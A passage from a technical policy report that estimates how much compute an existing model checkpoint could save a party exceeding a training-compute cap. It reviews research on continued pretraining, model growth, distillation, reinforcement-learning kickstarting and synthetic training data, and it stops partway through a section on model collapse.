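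Parmar and colleagues did not train a comparison model from random weights. But anyone without the checkpoint would have had to repeat roughly the original 8 trillion tokens of training to reach the same point, so the checkpoint probably saved about 96 percent of the compute. As with light post-training, the saved share is very large because the target model is so close to the checkpoint.

### The more training a model has had, the less further training gains

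Liew and Kato asked whether old training keeps its value as a model accumulates more of it. They trained six sizes of base model, from 15 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. The largest saw about 74 billion tokens. Then they either continued each model on code or mathematics, or enlarged it and trained it on more web text. After more than 450 runs, they found that the final loss L follows

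L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the second stage. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results, including E, the loss that no amount of text can remove. A version that covers different model sizes adds a term that shrinks as the model grows.

More original training has two opposing effects in this formula. The factor D₁^(−α₁) gets smaller, so the second stage starts at a lower loss. But the exponent on D₂ moves towards zero, so each further token in the second stage reduces the loss by less. The constant α₃ sets the strength of this second effect, which Liew and Kato call saturation.

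Their published constants allow a rough calculation for a network doubled by copying its layers. The last column shows how much each doubling of the second-stage tokens reduces the part of the loss that more text can still remove.

| Starting point | Exponent on new tokens | Reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained on 1 billion tokens | 0.057 | 3.9% |
| Base model trained on 74 billion tokens | 0.044 | 3.0% |
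| Base model trained on 10 trillion tokens | 0.029 | 2.0% |
| Random weights | 0.092 | 6.2% |

The enlarged network starts ahead but improves more slowly, so a network trained from random weights eventually catches up. The 10-trillion row goes more than a hundred times beyond any base model in the study. Saturation is milder when the network keeps its size, and α₃ for continued pretraining on code is about a third of its value for copied layers.

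The effect appears in every variant that Liew and Kato tried. It persists despite two remedies for forgetting, 25 percent replay and the use of checkpoints saved before the learning rate dropped. For layer copying, leaving out the interaction between D₁ and D₂ nearly triples the formula's error. They also found that heavily trained models have larger gradients at the start of the second stage, which suggests that the weights are in a steep region where further learning is difficult. Other possible signs, such as the overall size of the weights, showed no clear pattern.

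Saturation makes old training less valuable, but the old training did no harm in these measurements. Liew and Kato doubled a 500-million-weight network and compared versions whose base models had seen 9 and 74 billion tokens. The version with more original training was ahead by 0.008 after 148 billion further tokens and by 0.004 after 258 billion. The formula predicts that the order eventually reverses. Liew and Kato tested this by training a doubled 15-million-weight model for an extremely long time, but any difference was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

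Gupta and colleagues resumed training from earlier checkpoints of their 410-million-weight model, in case these adapted more easily, but the last checkpoint gave the best results. A party would therefore not gain by choosing a checkpoint from much earlier in the original run, though one from just before the final drop in learning rate may still be better than the last.

Liew and Kato's curve for training from random weights can also convert the 0.02 gap in the SlimPajama experiment into compute. Loss falls so slowly at this stage that a model trained from random weights would reach the continued model's loss after about 470 billion tokens instead of 600 billion. The continued model needed 300 billion new tokens, so its checkpoint saved about 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens used to train it, which makes e a little over one half.

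This estimate is rough because the curve comes from smaller models that split text into tokens differently. Ibrahim and colleagues also round their losses to two decimals, and that rounding alone means the estimate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. In the German experiment, where the average losses matched, practically all of the old training carried over. But that average weights English and German equally, and the continued model was slightly worse at English.

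### Building a larger network from a smaller one

Continued pretraining keeps the network at its old size, which eventually limits how good it can become. Model growth removes this limit by enlarging the network. Liew and Kato used two methods.

Stacking makes a trained model deeper by copying all its layers and placing the copies on top, so that 30 layers become 60. The part at the bottom that turns tokens into numbers and the part at the top that turns numbers into predictions stay the same. The stacked network does not compute the same thing as the original, since its upper layers receive inputs they did not receive in training, but in practice it learns quickly.

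Widening duplicates the units inside each layer. If the developer also divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies, the larger network at first gives exactly the same answers as the smaller one. Further training then lets the copies specialise.

A developer can also turn an ordinary (dense) model into a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The developer copies the relevant block of each layer several times, adds a router and continues training until the copies differ. This increases the number of weights much more than the compute per token. Liew and Kato cite a result in which 2 trillion tokens of dense training plus 0.4 trillion after the conversion matched 2.4 trillion tokens of training a mixture of experts from random weights, so the old model replaced about 83 percent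 of the tokens.

Other methods learn how to enlarge the model. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (Wang, Panda and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiGO, which computes the larger network's weights as learned combinations of the smaller network's weights. It saved 44.7 percent of the compute for BERT-Base and 22.5 percent for GPT2-Medium, two language models with a few hundred million weights or fewer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists published savings from model growth ranging from 20 to 76 percent.

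Percentages like these do not apply to breakouts of every size. Under the saved-share formula, a saving of 76 percent with full carry-over requires a base model whose training used 76 percent of the target's compute. If the target needs ten times the checkpoint's compute, each old FLOP would have to replace more than seven new ones to give the same saving.

An old FLOP can replace slightly more than one new FLOP, because a small network makes quick progress early in training and the developer needs the extra compute for a large one only later. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) compares models grown from existing mixtures of experts with models trained from random weights at the same total compute, including the old training, and finds the grown ones equal or slightly better. This puts e at about 1 or slightly above.

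Liew and Kato's formula gives a much worse forecast for large models. They calculate the point beyond which a party would do better to train a network twice the size from random weights than to grow it from the checkpoint, assuming the second stage is as long as the original training. They put this point at 13 trillion tokens for a base model with 100 billion weights. By the same formula, it falls to about 2.6 trillion tokens for a base model with a trillion weights.

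The two findings are hard to reconcile at frontier scale. *Beyond Sunk Costs* covers mixtures of experts, which may saturate differently from the dense networks that Liew and Kato stacked. The 13-trillion figure also depends on extrapolating a curve from models with at most a billion weights, and α₃ strongly affects the result that far beyond the data. The figure is a reason to doubt that growth will work as well on heavily trained models as it did on BERT, but it is weak evidence that growth will fail.

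### Fine-tuning heavily trained models

A party that only post-trains its checkpoint, without further pretraining, faces a related risk. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained each on the same examples of following instructions. For Ai2's 1-billion-weight OLMo model, checkpoints from beyond 2.5 trillion tokens did worse after this training than earlier ones, both at following instructions and on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. The same happened when the researchers trained the model to handle images as well as text.

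The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, which the researchers tested up to 3 trillion tokens. It appeared in the smaller model at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while the larger one had been trained on only about 430. If the effect depends on this ratio, most large models are well below the level at which it appears.

Timing may also matter for the choice of training text. If some kinds of text work much better from the beginning of pretraining, a party with an old checkpoint could not get the full benefit of data methods invented after the cap. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter et al., 2025) found that models pretrained without worked examples of reasoning could not fully catch up through later fine-tuning, even with more examples.

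Other results, however, favor adding data late. The NVIDIA team got 54.3 percent accuracy when it saved its question-and-answer examples for the last 50 billion tokens of the extra training, and 53.4 percent when it used them throughout. Ibrahim and colleagues' continued models predicted SlimPajama slightly better than the models that had mixed it in from the start. Adding text late therefore seems to work well for giving a model knowledge and improving how it answers. For reasoning, an old network may be at some disadvantage, which would put β, the fraction of new methods' benefit that it can use, below 1 even without a change of architecture.

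### Whether the results hold at frontier scale

The table compares the largest base models in these studies with a hypothetical dense model with a trillion weights, trained using 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute figures use the standard approximation of six FLOP per weight per token.

| Base model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liew and Kato | 1.1 billion | 74 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ | 68 |
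| Gupta and colleagues | 410 million | 300 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 730 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 9.6 billion | 300 billion | 2 × 10²² | 31 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 1 × 10²³ | 430 |
| Parmar and colleagues | 15 billion | 8 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 530 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 10²⁶ | 17 |

Whether the frontier model counts as heavily trained depends on the measure. It was trained on more tokens than any model in the experiments, but on fewer tokens per weight. Liew and Kato's formula, in which saturation depends on the number of tokens, predicts that further training would be inefficient. *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tokens per weight to predict how well a model will adapt. If that is the right measure, the largest models may be among the easiest to continue training. A mixture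 of experts would fall somewhere in between, because it uses only some of its weights for each token and so can be trained on more tokens with the same compute.

The little direct evidence on size is mildly encouraging for a party with a checkpoint. The gap to full retraining stayed at 0.02 between 405 million and 9.6 billion weights, and the larger model forgot slightly less without replay. The NVIDIA model, which is within a factor of about 140 of the hypothetical one, still improved readily after 8 trillion tokens, though its gains slowed sharply after the first 100 billion additional tokens.

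In the earlier example of 10,000 chips, a 10²⁶ FLOP checkpoint and a target of 5 × 10²⁶, an e between 0.57 and 1 would save between 67 and 117 days out of 584. But those values come from runs that at most doubled the original compute and kept the network the same size. With five times the compute, a developer would more naturally train a network about twice as large on about two and a half times as much text. For such a run, *Beyond Sunk Costs* suggests a saving of around 117 days, while Liew and Kato's formula suggests no saving.

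## Experiments on distilling an old model into a successor

In distillation, the student starts from random weights and learns from the old model's outputs. Unlike a network in continued pretraining, it can therefore have any size or architecture and be trained with every method invented since the cap. It also avoids whatever makes heavily trained weights hard to train further. But it has to learn everything again, and from a teacher weaker than the model a breakout is meant to produce. In experiments, a teacher speeds up early training a great deal and later training much less.

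### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining looks only at the token that actually comes next, and the loss is −log q(next token), where q is the model's probability. In distillation on full probabilities, teacher and student read the same text, and training pushes the student towards the teacher's whole list:

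L_distill = −τ² Σₐ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, with p for the teacher's probability and q for the student's. The loss is lowest when the two lists agree. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value above 1 flattens the lists and gives unlikely tokens more influence. Developers can also mix in the ordinary loss, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

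L = (1 − λ) L_ordinary + λ L_distill

Suppose a text reads "She poured the milk into the" and continues with "jug". Ordinary training rewards only "jug". A good teacher model might assign a probability of 30 percent to "glass", 20 percent to "bowl", 10 percent to "jug" and almost nothing to "window", so a student trained on these probabilities learns about several continuations from one position. This is one common explanation for why students need fewer tokens, though researchers still disagree about why distillation works.

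In distillation on sampled text, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it with the ordinary loss. The student gets less information from each position, because it sees one token instead of a list of probabilities. But the developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, and the two models can split text into tokens differently, whereas distillation on full probabilities normally requires them to share a vocabulary.

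### What the teacher's work costs

Of the six FLOP per weight per token that training takes, two compute the output and four work out the correction. Running the teacher takes only the first two. For a student with 10 billion weights, a teacher with 100 billion and a trillion tokens of text:

student's training: 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

teacher's outputs: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The teacher uses more than three times as much compute as the student. If distillation halves the number of tokens the student needs, the student's own compute falls by 50 percent. But adding the teacher's compute brings the total to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice what it takes to train the student without distillation.

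In general, distilling from a teacher with N_T weights into a student with N_S weights adds N_T/(3N_S) times the compute of training the student alone. The last column shows how much distillation must reduce the number of training tokens before it saves compute.

| Teacher's size relative to the student's | Teacher's work relative to the student's training | Tokens must fall below |
|---|---|---|
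| 10 times | 333% | 23% |
| 3 times | 100% | 50% |
| Equal | 33% | 75% |
| Half | 17% | 86% |
| One tenth | 3% | 97% |

Companies mostly distil large models into smaller ones that are cheap to run, so these cases fall in the top rows of the table. A breakout would more likely need a successor larger than its teacher, and the teacher would then contribute only modestly to the successor's training.

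The teacher's computation may also not count toward the cap at all if the developer already stored its outputs during an earlier project. But the full outputs for a trillion tokens of text take up 200,000 TB, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. Keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, at about six bytes each, reduces this to 600 TB.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

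The largest controlled study comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. At Apple, they trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some experiments held the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and training, while others did the reverse. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, with λ and τ both at 1. The results fit a formula of this form to within about 1 percent:

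L_S = L_T + G × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants, and G depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with equal losses are equally useful. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student if it is too far ahead, because its probabilities then reflect patterns that the student cannot learn.

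When a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to some compute budget, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up, and distillation needs more compute to get close to the lowest loss a network of that size can reach. A party with limited chips would probably stop well short of that point, which favours distillation. But the formula also requires better teachers for larger students, and a party breaking out of the cap would be training a large student with the best teacher it already had.

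Busbridge and colleagues calculate that a student with 500 million weights can reach a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and one with 10 billion weights can reach 2.2 with about half. They write that these figures include the compute used to train the teacher. That contradicts their finding that distillation never saves compute when the teacher's training is counted, so the figures almost certainly apply to a teacher that already exists.

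These calculations also assume an idealised teacher. When only the compute for running the teacher is counted, the best teacher is a small network trained for extremely long. The calculations allowed up to 10¹⁷ training tokens, almost 6,000 times the 17 trillion used to train the hypothetical frontier model described earlier. A party that already has a particular teacher would have to use it as it is, and would save less compute.

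The finding that distillation never saves compute when the teacher's training is counted also means that e, the fraction of old compute that carries over, cannot exceed 1. The compute used to train the teacher, C₀, plus the compute used to distill the student is always at least T, the compute needed to train the student in the ordinary way. Distillation therefore saves at most C₀.

This ceiling is extrapolated from models with fewer than 13 billion weights and a single collection of web text. Most of the models scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, so the formula describes how well models predict text and may not apply to reasoning.

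In the running example, full carry-over reduces the student's training from 584 days to 467. If the checkpoint has a trillion weights, a student with the same balance of weights and text would have about 2.2 trillion. Running the teacher on every token would add 15 percent, or 70 days, to the student's training, reducing the net saving from 117 days to 47. If the teacher were needed for only the first fifth of the student's text, it would add 14 days, leaving a saving of up to 103 days. Busbridge and colleagues suggest this kind of schedule, with distillation first and ordinary training afterwards, but leave it for future work.

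Engineers can also combine distillation with the old weights by pruning. They delete the less useful parts of a trained network, then distil the original into what remains to repair the damage. Busbridge and colleagues list the Minitron models, which were made this way, among several families in which distillation beat ordinary pretraining, though they also cite a study that found the opposite. Pruning makes a network smaller, so it cannot by itself produce a breakout's larger successor. It might produce a teacher that takes less compute to run, since a smaller teacher works equally well if its loss is the same.

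### Whether a student can pass its teacher

According to the formula, a student with unlimited size and data ends up with exactly the teacher's loss, because training rewards it only for matching the teacher. The formula never predicts a loss below the teacher's, but some of the measured students did beat their teachers. Pure imitation is still a poor way to get far ahead of the teacher. In the experiments where students reliably passed their teachers, they also had something else to learn from.

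The 2018 experiment that Matthew Barnett used for his estimate of reuse efficiency is the best known. At DeepMind, Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 30 tasks in a three-dimensional game world, including finding a way through mazes and playing laser tag. They scored the agents as a percentage of human performance, averaged over the tasks. To the usual objective of earning rewards they added a term for agreeing with the teacher:

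L = L_reward + λ × (mismatch with the teacher's choice of action)

The weight λ changes during training, so the student can imitate at first and then follow its own rewards. One teacher was a small network that had trained on 10 billion frames of play and scored 39.7, and the student was a much deeper network.

| Score reached | Frames without a teacher | Frames with one small teacher | Speed-up |
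|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.99 billion | 0.13 billion | about 7 times |
| 40 | 3.26 billion | 1.39 billion | 2.35 times |
| 50 | 8.14 billion | 5.31 billion | 1.53 times |

The student saved more than half of the training frames needed to reach the teacher's level, but only 35 percent of those needed to get well past that level. The number of frames saved grew from about 0.9 billion to 2.8 billion, but total training grew faster.

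To surpass its teacher by much, the student also had to stop imitating it. With λ fixed at 1, the student finished at 41.2, barely above its teacher. When λ fell steadily to zero over the first 2 billion frames, it finished at 60.8, compared with 51.9 for the same network without a teacher. Some schedules that gave the teacher a stronger or longer influence ended slightly below 51.9. A badly chosen schedule could therefore lose the whole benefit, and a party attempting one very large run would have little chance to try several schedules.

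The 9.58-times speed-up comes from a different experiment, which used a separate expert teacher for each task. The student in that experiment reached a score of 50 after 0.85 billion frames instead of 8.14 billion, and finished at 73.8. These counts exclude the frames used to train the experts. If each of the 30 experts needed more than about 240 million frames, training them took more frames than the student saved.

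Several specialised teachers can still produce a student that no single teacher could match across all the tasks. In a version of laser tag with one opponent, the expert for that task met its opponent so rarely that it learned nothing. The student mastered the task anyway because skill transferred from another expert, which had trained against three opponents. A party with old models that are strong in different fields might benefit similarly. The 1.53 figure is more relevant to a party with only one old model.

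Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to make this kind of reuse standard practice. Their main teacher had learned ten Atari games from 400 million frames, which took a week on one chip. They gave new students only 10 million frames and withdrew the teacher after 6 million. Students trained with five existing methods, including kickstarting, failed to reach the teacher's level within the 10 million frames. In the team's own method, QDagger, the student first imitates saved records of the teacher's play, then learns from its own play while the teacher's corrections fade out. Students trained this way passed the teacher in 75 percent of runs.

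Reaching the teacher's level in a fortieth of the frames is a large saving, but this is again a level the party already has. In another Atari experiment, the student had a deeper network and a better learning algorithm than its teacher. It passed the teacher within 5 million frames, and after 50 million it nearly matched the same network trained without a teacher for 100 million. The teacher therefore roughly halved the training needed for a clearly better agent with a new design.

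The results were weaker in two harder settings. For a simulated running robot, the student led for the first 10 million steps, but the agent without a teacher then caught up and finished at about the same level. For steering high-altitude balloons, the teacher had trained for 40 days on a large cluster. One student with a new design passed the teacher after about half a day of training, which no agent without a teacher managed, but training the old network further worked even better. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the old network had trained over a wider region, and its weights held knowledge that the student did not pick up from its behaviour. A party whose old architecture is still good might likewise gain more by continuing to train the old weights.

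Results from games probably overstate the benefit for pretraining. An agent with random weights may act for a long time before it earns any reward, and a teacher lets it skip this stage. A language model in pretraining gets a correction at every token from the beginning, so a teacher helps less. Results from games may apply better to reinforcement learning in post-training, where rewards for difficult tasks can also be rare.

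When a weaker model teaches a stronger one, researchers call it weak-to-strong training. Ildiz and colleagues prove, for a simplified statistical model, that a student can do better with a weaker teacher's labels than with the same number of correct ones. But the teacher does not change the rate at which errors fall as the data grow, which is consistent with the scaling law from Apple. If this holds for frontier models, an old teacher gives its successor a head start but does not make it improve faster afterwards. Experiments in which the stronger student has already been pretrained are little help in estimating the compute a breakout would save, since pretraining would take most of the compute the party needs.

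A party with several old models could also combine them. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained eight models with 300 million weights each on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. Averaging the eight models' raw scores gave a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single model. They then trained one new model of the same size, from random weights, on a mix of the original text and text written by the ensemble. Its loss was 3.36, which kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model.

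Even a single teacher of the same size produced a student with a loss of about 3.43. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that networks with different random starts learn different features of the data, so a new student combines the features it learns itself with those its teacher learned. Mixing in the original text is important because training only on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

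These results show that a student can outperform its teachers without a larger network or new outside text, but not that distillation saves compute, because Kim and colleagues were looking for the best use of limited text with unlimited compute. The student needed eight trained teachers, the text they wrote, and a full training run of its own. A party with eight retained models would already have the teachers, but models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so they may have fewer useful differences than one would expect from eight models. The experiment also used about 85,000 times fewer tokens than the hypothetical frontier model.

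### The estimate of ten times less compute

Pistillo and Villalobos, writing on legal compute thresholds, estimate that distillation, kickstarting and reincarnation could reduce training compute by up to about ten times while matching or improving capabilities. They base part of this estimate on the sizes of distilled models. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, and Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. From such cases they assume that a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher and infer that it needs ten times less compute.

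To measure how much compute distillation saves, researchers have to compare the student with a model trained without distillation that performs equally well. The student's smaller size isn't enough to show a saving, because a student with a tenth of its teacher's weights, trained on the same number of tokens, uses a tenth of the compute even if the teacher contributes nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one such comparison for language models, using data from the 2023 paper *MiniLLM*. The best distilled models there matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute.

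The rest of the estimate comes from the experiments on games. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the kickstarting result of 9.58 times, which required a separate expert for each task. For reincarnation, they give savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier model and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. The Atari student with a new network, which needed half as many frames, is at the bottom of the second range, and the single-teacher kickstarting result of 1.53 times is below it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. Ten times may be defensible as a cautious upper limit for a regulator, but it is too high as a forecast for a breakout.

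The figure is more plausible when the successor is only slightly better than its teacher. If distillation can save at most the compute used to train the teacher, a tenfold reduction, which saves 90 percent of the new run's compute, is possible only when the successor would need no more than 1.11 times the teacher's compute without distillation. For a 2.5-fold reduction, the limit is 1.67 times. A successor that would need five times the teacher's compute could get at most a 1.25-fold reduction, even if running the teacher took no compute.

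## Experiments on training with data an old model writes

A new network can learn from an old model's output probabilities or from text the old model writes. In experiments with small networks, mixing such text with ordinary web pages has made pretraining several times faster. But small models write most of this text about as well as large ones, so little of the speedup depends on having a retained frontier checkpoint. The likely exception is solutions to hard problems, which only a strong model can produce.

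### What each kind of data adds

The most common method is rewriting, in which the old model turns a web page into another form, such as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The model changes the wording and arrangement but takes the facts from the page. This can help because networks learn facts rather literally. For example, a network trained on "A is B" does not learn from it that "B is A", a known weakness that *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions.

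An old model that rewrites documents can also add facts and errors from its own weights. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used a model with about a billion weights to turn documents into questions and answers. The answer was wrong or unsupported by the document in 57 percent of cases. After they trained the model with a reward for staying faithful to the source, 96 percent of its output was faithful.

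A model can also write new text, such as a textbook chapter on the laws of motion, from a short prompt. The facts in that text come from the model's weights, and so ultimately from its training data. A party that still has the data gets a condensed version of it, while one that lost the data or never had it gets part of its content, along with the model's mistakes.

In grading and filtering, the model scores existing documents and the developer trains on the best ones. The model adds only the scores and writes no training text. For FineWeb-Edu, a web collection, developers used Llama 3 70B to rate educational value from 0 to 5. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained identical small models on text from the top and bottom of that scale. Training on the top-rated text gave an average score of 11.8 on their set of 12 benchmarks,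 compared with 8.8 for the bottom-rated text.

Finally, a model can attempt a problem many times, and a checker can filter the attempts by comparing the final answer with a known one, running software tests or verifying a formal proof. The remaining solutions are better than the model's average output because the checker adds information about which attempts worked. If one attempt in four passes, the checker adds log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information per remaining solution. If one in a hundred passes, it adds 6.6 bits. The model must still succeed occasionally, and a checker that tests only final answers will let through bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. A file of checked solutions can train any network, whereas reinforcement learning uses the same information but stores the result in one network's weights.

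### Speed-ups from rewritten web text

Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of synthetic text in pretraining. It covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights wrote the synthetic text, and the baseline was unfiltered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the baseline's validation loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web text, and training only on made-up textbooks gave a notably higher loss. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent.

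*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports a similar speed-up. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 23.2 billion tokens of the company's mix matched the same network trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, so training was 7.7 times faster. But the company started from carefully selected pages, so part of the gain came from selection and didn't depend on rewriting. Compared with a mix containing Nvidia's synthetic text, training was 2.7 times faster.

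DatologyAI separated the two effects in smaller experiments. In each one, it trained a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, 10 billion of which were the same high-quality web text every time.

| The other half of the training text | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same high-quality text again | 45.5% |
| Low-quality web text | 45.6% |
| Low-quality web text, rewritten | 48.6% |
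| The same high-quality text, rewritten | 49.2% |

Rewriting clearly helps, even when the model has already trained on the original. But accuracy gains do not convert directly into compute, and these gains are smaller than the headline speed-up suggests.

At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, Niklaus and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They generated over a trillion tokens and tested them on models with 1.2 billion weights, each trained on 21 billion tokens. Models trained on good filtered web text scored 13.8. Those trained on mixtures containing tables, mathematics problems, tutorials or lists of common questions scored between 14.3 and 15.3, and the best later recipe reached 17.2. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those also trained on web pages. With tutorials, for example, they scored 12.3 instead of 14.3.

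Some of this improvement may come from models learning the format of the tests. Rewritten text helped most with reading comprehension and factual questions, and it slightly hurt common-sense tests that resemble ordinary prose. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring loss on natural text. They found that the advantage of synthetic text held up less well as models grew than as training data grew, and a frontier model has hundreds of times more weights than the largest model they trained.

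### How good the old model has to be

All three teams found that making the generator larger brings little or no benefit beyond a fairly small size. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights produced better data than one with 3 billion, but the 70-billion version did no better than the 8-billion one, and for one style of rewriting it did worse. *BeyondWeb* reports only small gains beyond 3 billion weights. In the Hugging Face tests, text from a Gemma model with 1 billion weights gave a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for text from one with 27 billion. Results were much the same for larger students. When the student had 6.2 billion weights, moving from the 1-billion to the 12-billion generator added 0.2 points.

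Variety in synthetic training data seems to matter more than how well each output follows instructions. Niklaus and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 write mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions in every case they examined, but 115 of 1,000 outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 included a complete solution only 68 percent of the time, yet student models learned more from its output.

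So a party attempting a breakout without a frontier checkpoint could still get most of the benefit of rewriting. Training a generator with a billion weights on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, well below the 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues would permit for new runs. The small generators in these experiments may owe some of their skill to larger teachers, so one built without outside help might be worse. Training it would still take about three thousand times less compute than training a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

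Rewriting therefore reduces the compute needed to replace old frontier weights, as other improvements in training methods do. Dividing the estimated compute for a breakout by five or ten to account for this speed-up would count much of the gain twice, because leading developers already train on rewritten text and a target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is based on their models.

All of these comparisons concern rewriting, a task that needs little knowledge and less reasoning. They don't show that a small model could supply checked solutions to difficult problems. If a small model almost never solves a problem, a developer can run it for years without getting a usable solution. An old frontier model would help substantially with such problems.

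### Making scarce text go further

Synthetic data might also help a party that runs out of human text. A run with five times the compute of the hypothetical trillion-weight model would use about 38 trillion tokens, and Ai2's cleaned pool holds nine trillion. Two studies restricted the supply of text to see how much of the shortage a model could make up for.

Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, wanted to generate training data without knowledge from a stronger model. They first found pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They then trained a network already pretrained on that text to write the second document of a pair when given the first, and used it to write new documents for another pretraining run. Given a review of San Diego coffee houses, for instance, it wrote an essay on espresso machines.

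The experiments used networks with 3 billion weights and two token budgets. The baseline repeated the available text 20 times, and the ideal comparison had up to 20 times as much fresh text.

| Training tokens | Human text available | Synthetic text | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 2.3 points | 5.5 points |
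| 1 trillion | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |

The synthetic documents provided 42 percent of the benefit of fresh text at the smaller budget and 48 percent at the larger. An automated check found factual errors in 15 percent of the synthetic documents at the smaller budget and 9 percent at the larger, compared with 2 percent of human-written documents.

Yang and colleagues match only the tokens in the final run, although they call the comparison compute-matched. They don't count the compute used to train the network that writes the documents. If that network took a full 200-billion-token run, the whole procedure would need more than twice the compute of the baseline. A party with an old checkpoint has already trained that network, so the checkpoint has some value, although the experiment doesn't show that it saves compute compared with finding more human text.

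Yu and Xiong made limited text more useful for training by adapting how it was rewritten to the student model. Whenever the student stopped improving during pretraining, they retrained the model that rewrote the text, with rewards for quality, faithfulness and usefulness to the student at that point. They then added the new rewritings to the student's existing training data. They measured the result in effective tokens, the number of tokens of fresh text, each used once, that would give the same performance.

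| Weights | Human text available | Tokens in the synthetic run | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 48.0 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 56.8 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 69.9 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion |

The method stretched the text 3.4 to 5.2 times further than repetition did. For the two larger models, the third and fifth columns are nearly equal, so a token of this mixture helped about as much as a token of fresh text. The method solves a shortage of text but doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, and generating the rewritings takes extra compute.

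Whether that shortage would hold up a breakout depends on its size. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that a model can be trained on the same text four times with almost the same benefit as fresh text. Four passes through Ai2's nine trillion tokens give 36 trillion, nearly enough for the fivefold target. A tenfold target would need about 54 trillion, or six passes, and the advantage of synthetic text would matter more.

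### Model collapse

A party that relies on model-written text risks passing errors from one model to the next. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality decayed, which they called model collapse. Rare words and facts tend to disappear first, because a finite sample may miss them and the next model cannot learn what its training text doesn't contain.

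In that design, each generation's synthetic data replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead added each model's output to the original human data and the synthetic data from earlier generations, and collapse did not occur. They argue that accumulating data prevents collapse, contrary to earlier claims that keeping real data only delays it.

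A simple case shows why the designs differ. Suppose each "model" is only an estimate of an average, calculated from n measurements, and it generates n new measurements scattered around its estimate. Under replacement, each generation inherits the previous error and adds a new one of the same typical size. If σ² is the variance of a single measurement, the expected squared error after k generations is

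replacement: k × σ²/n

Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the data in generation k, so it moves the estimate by only 1/k as much:

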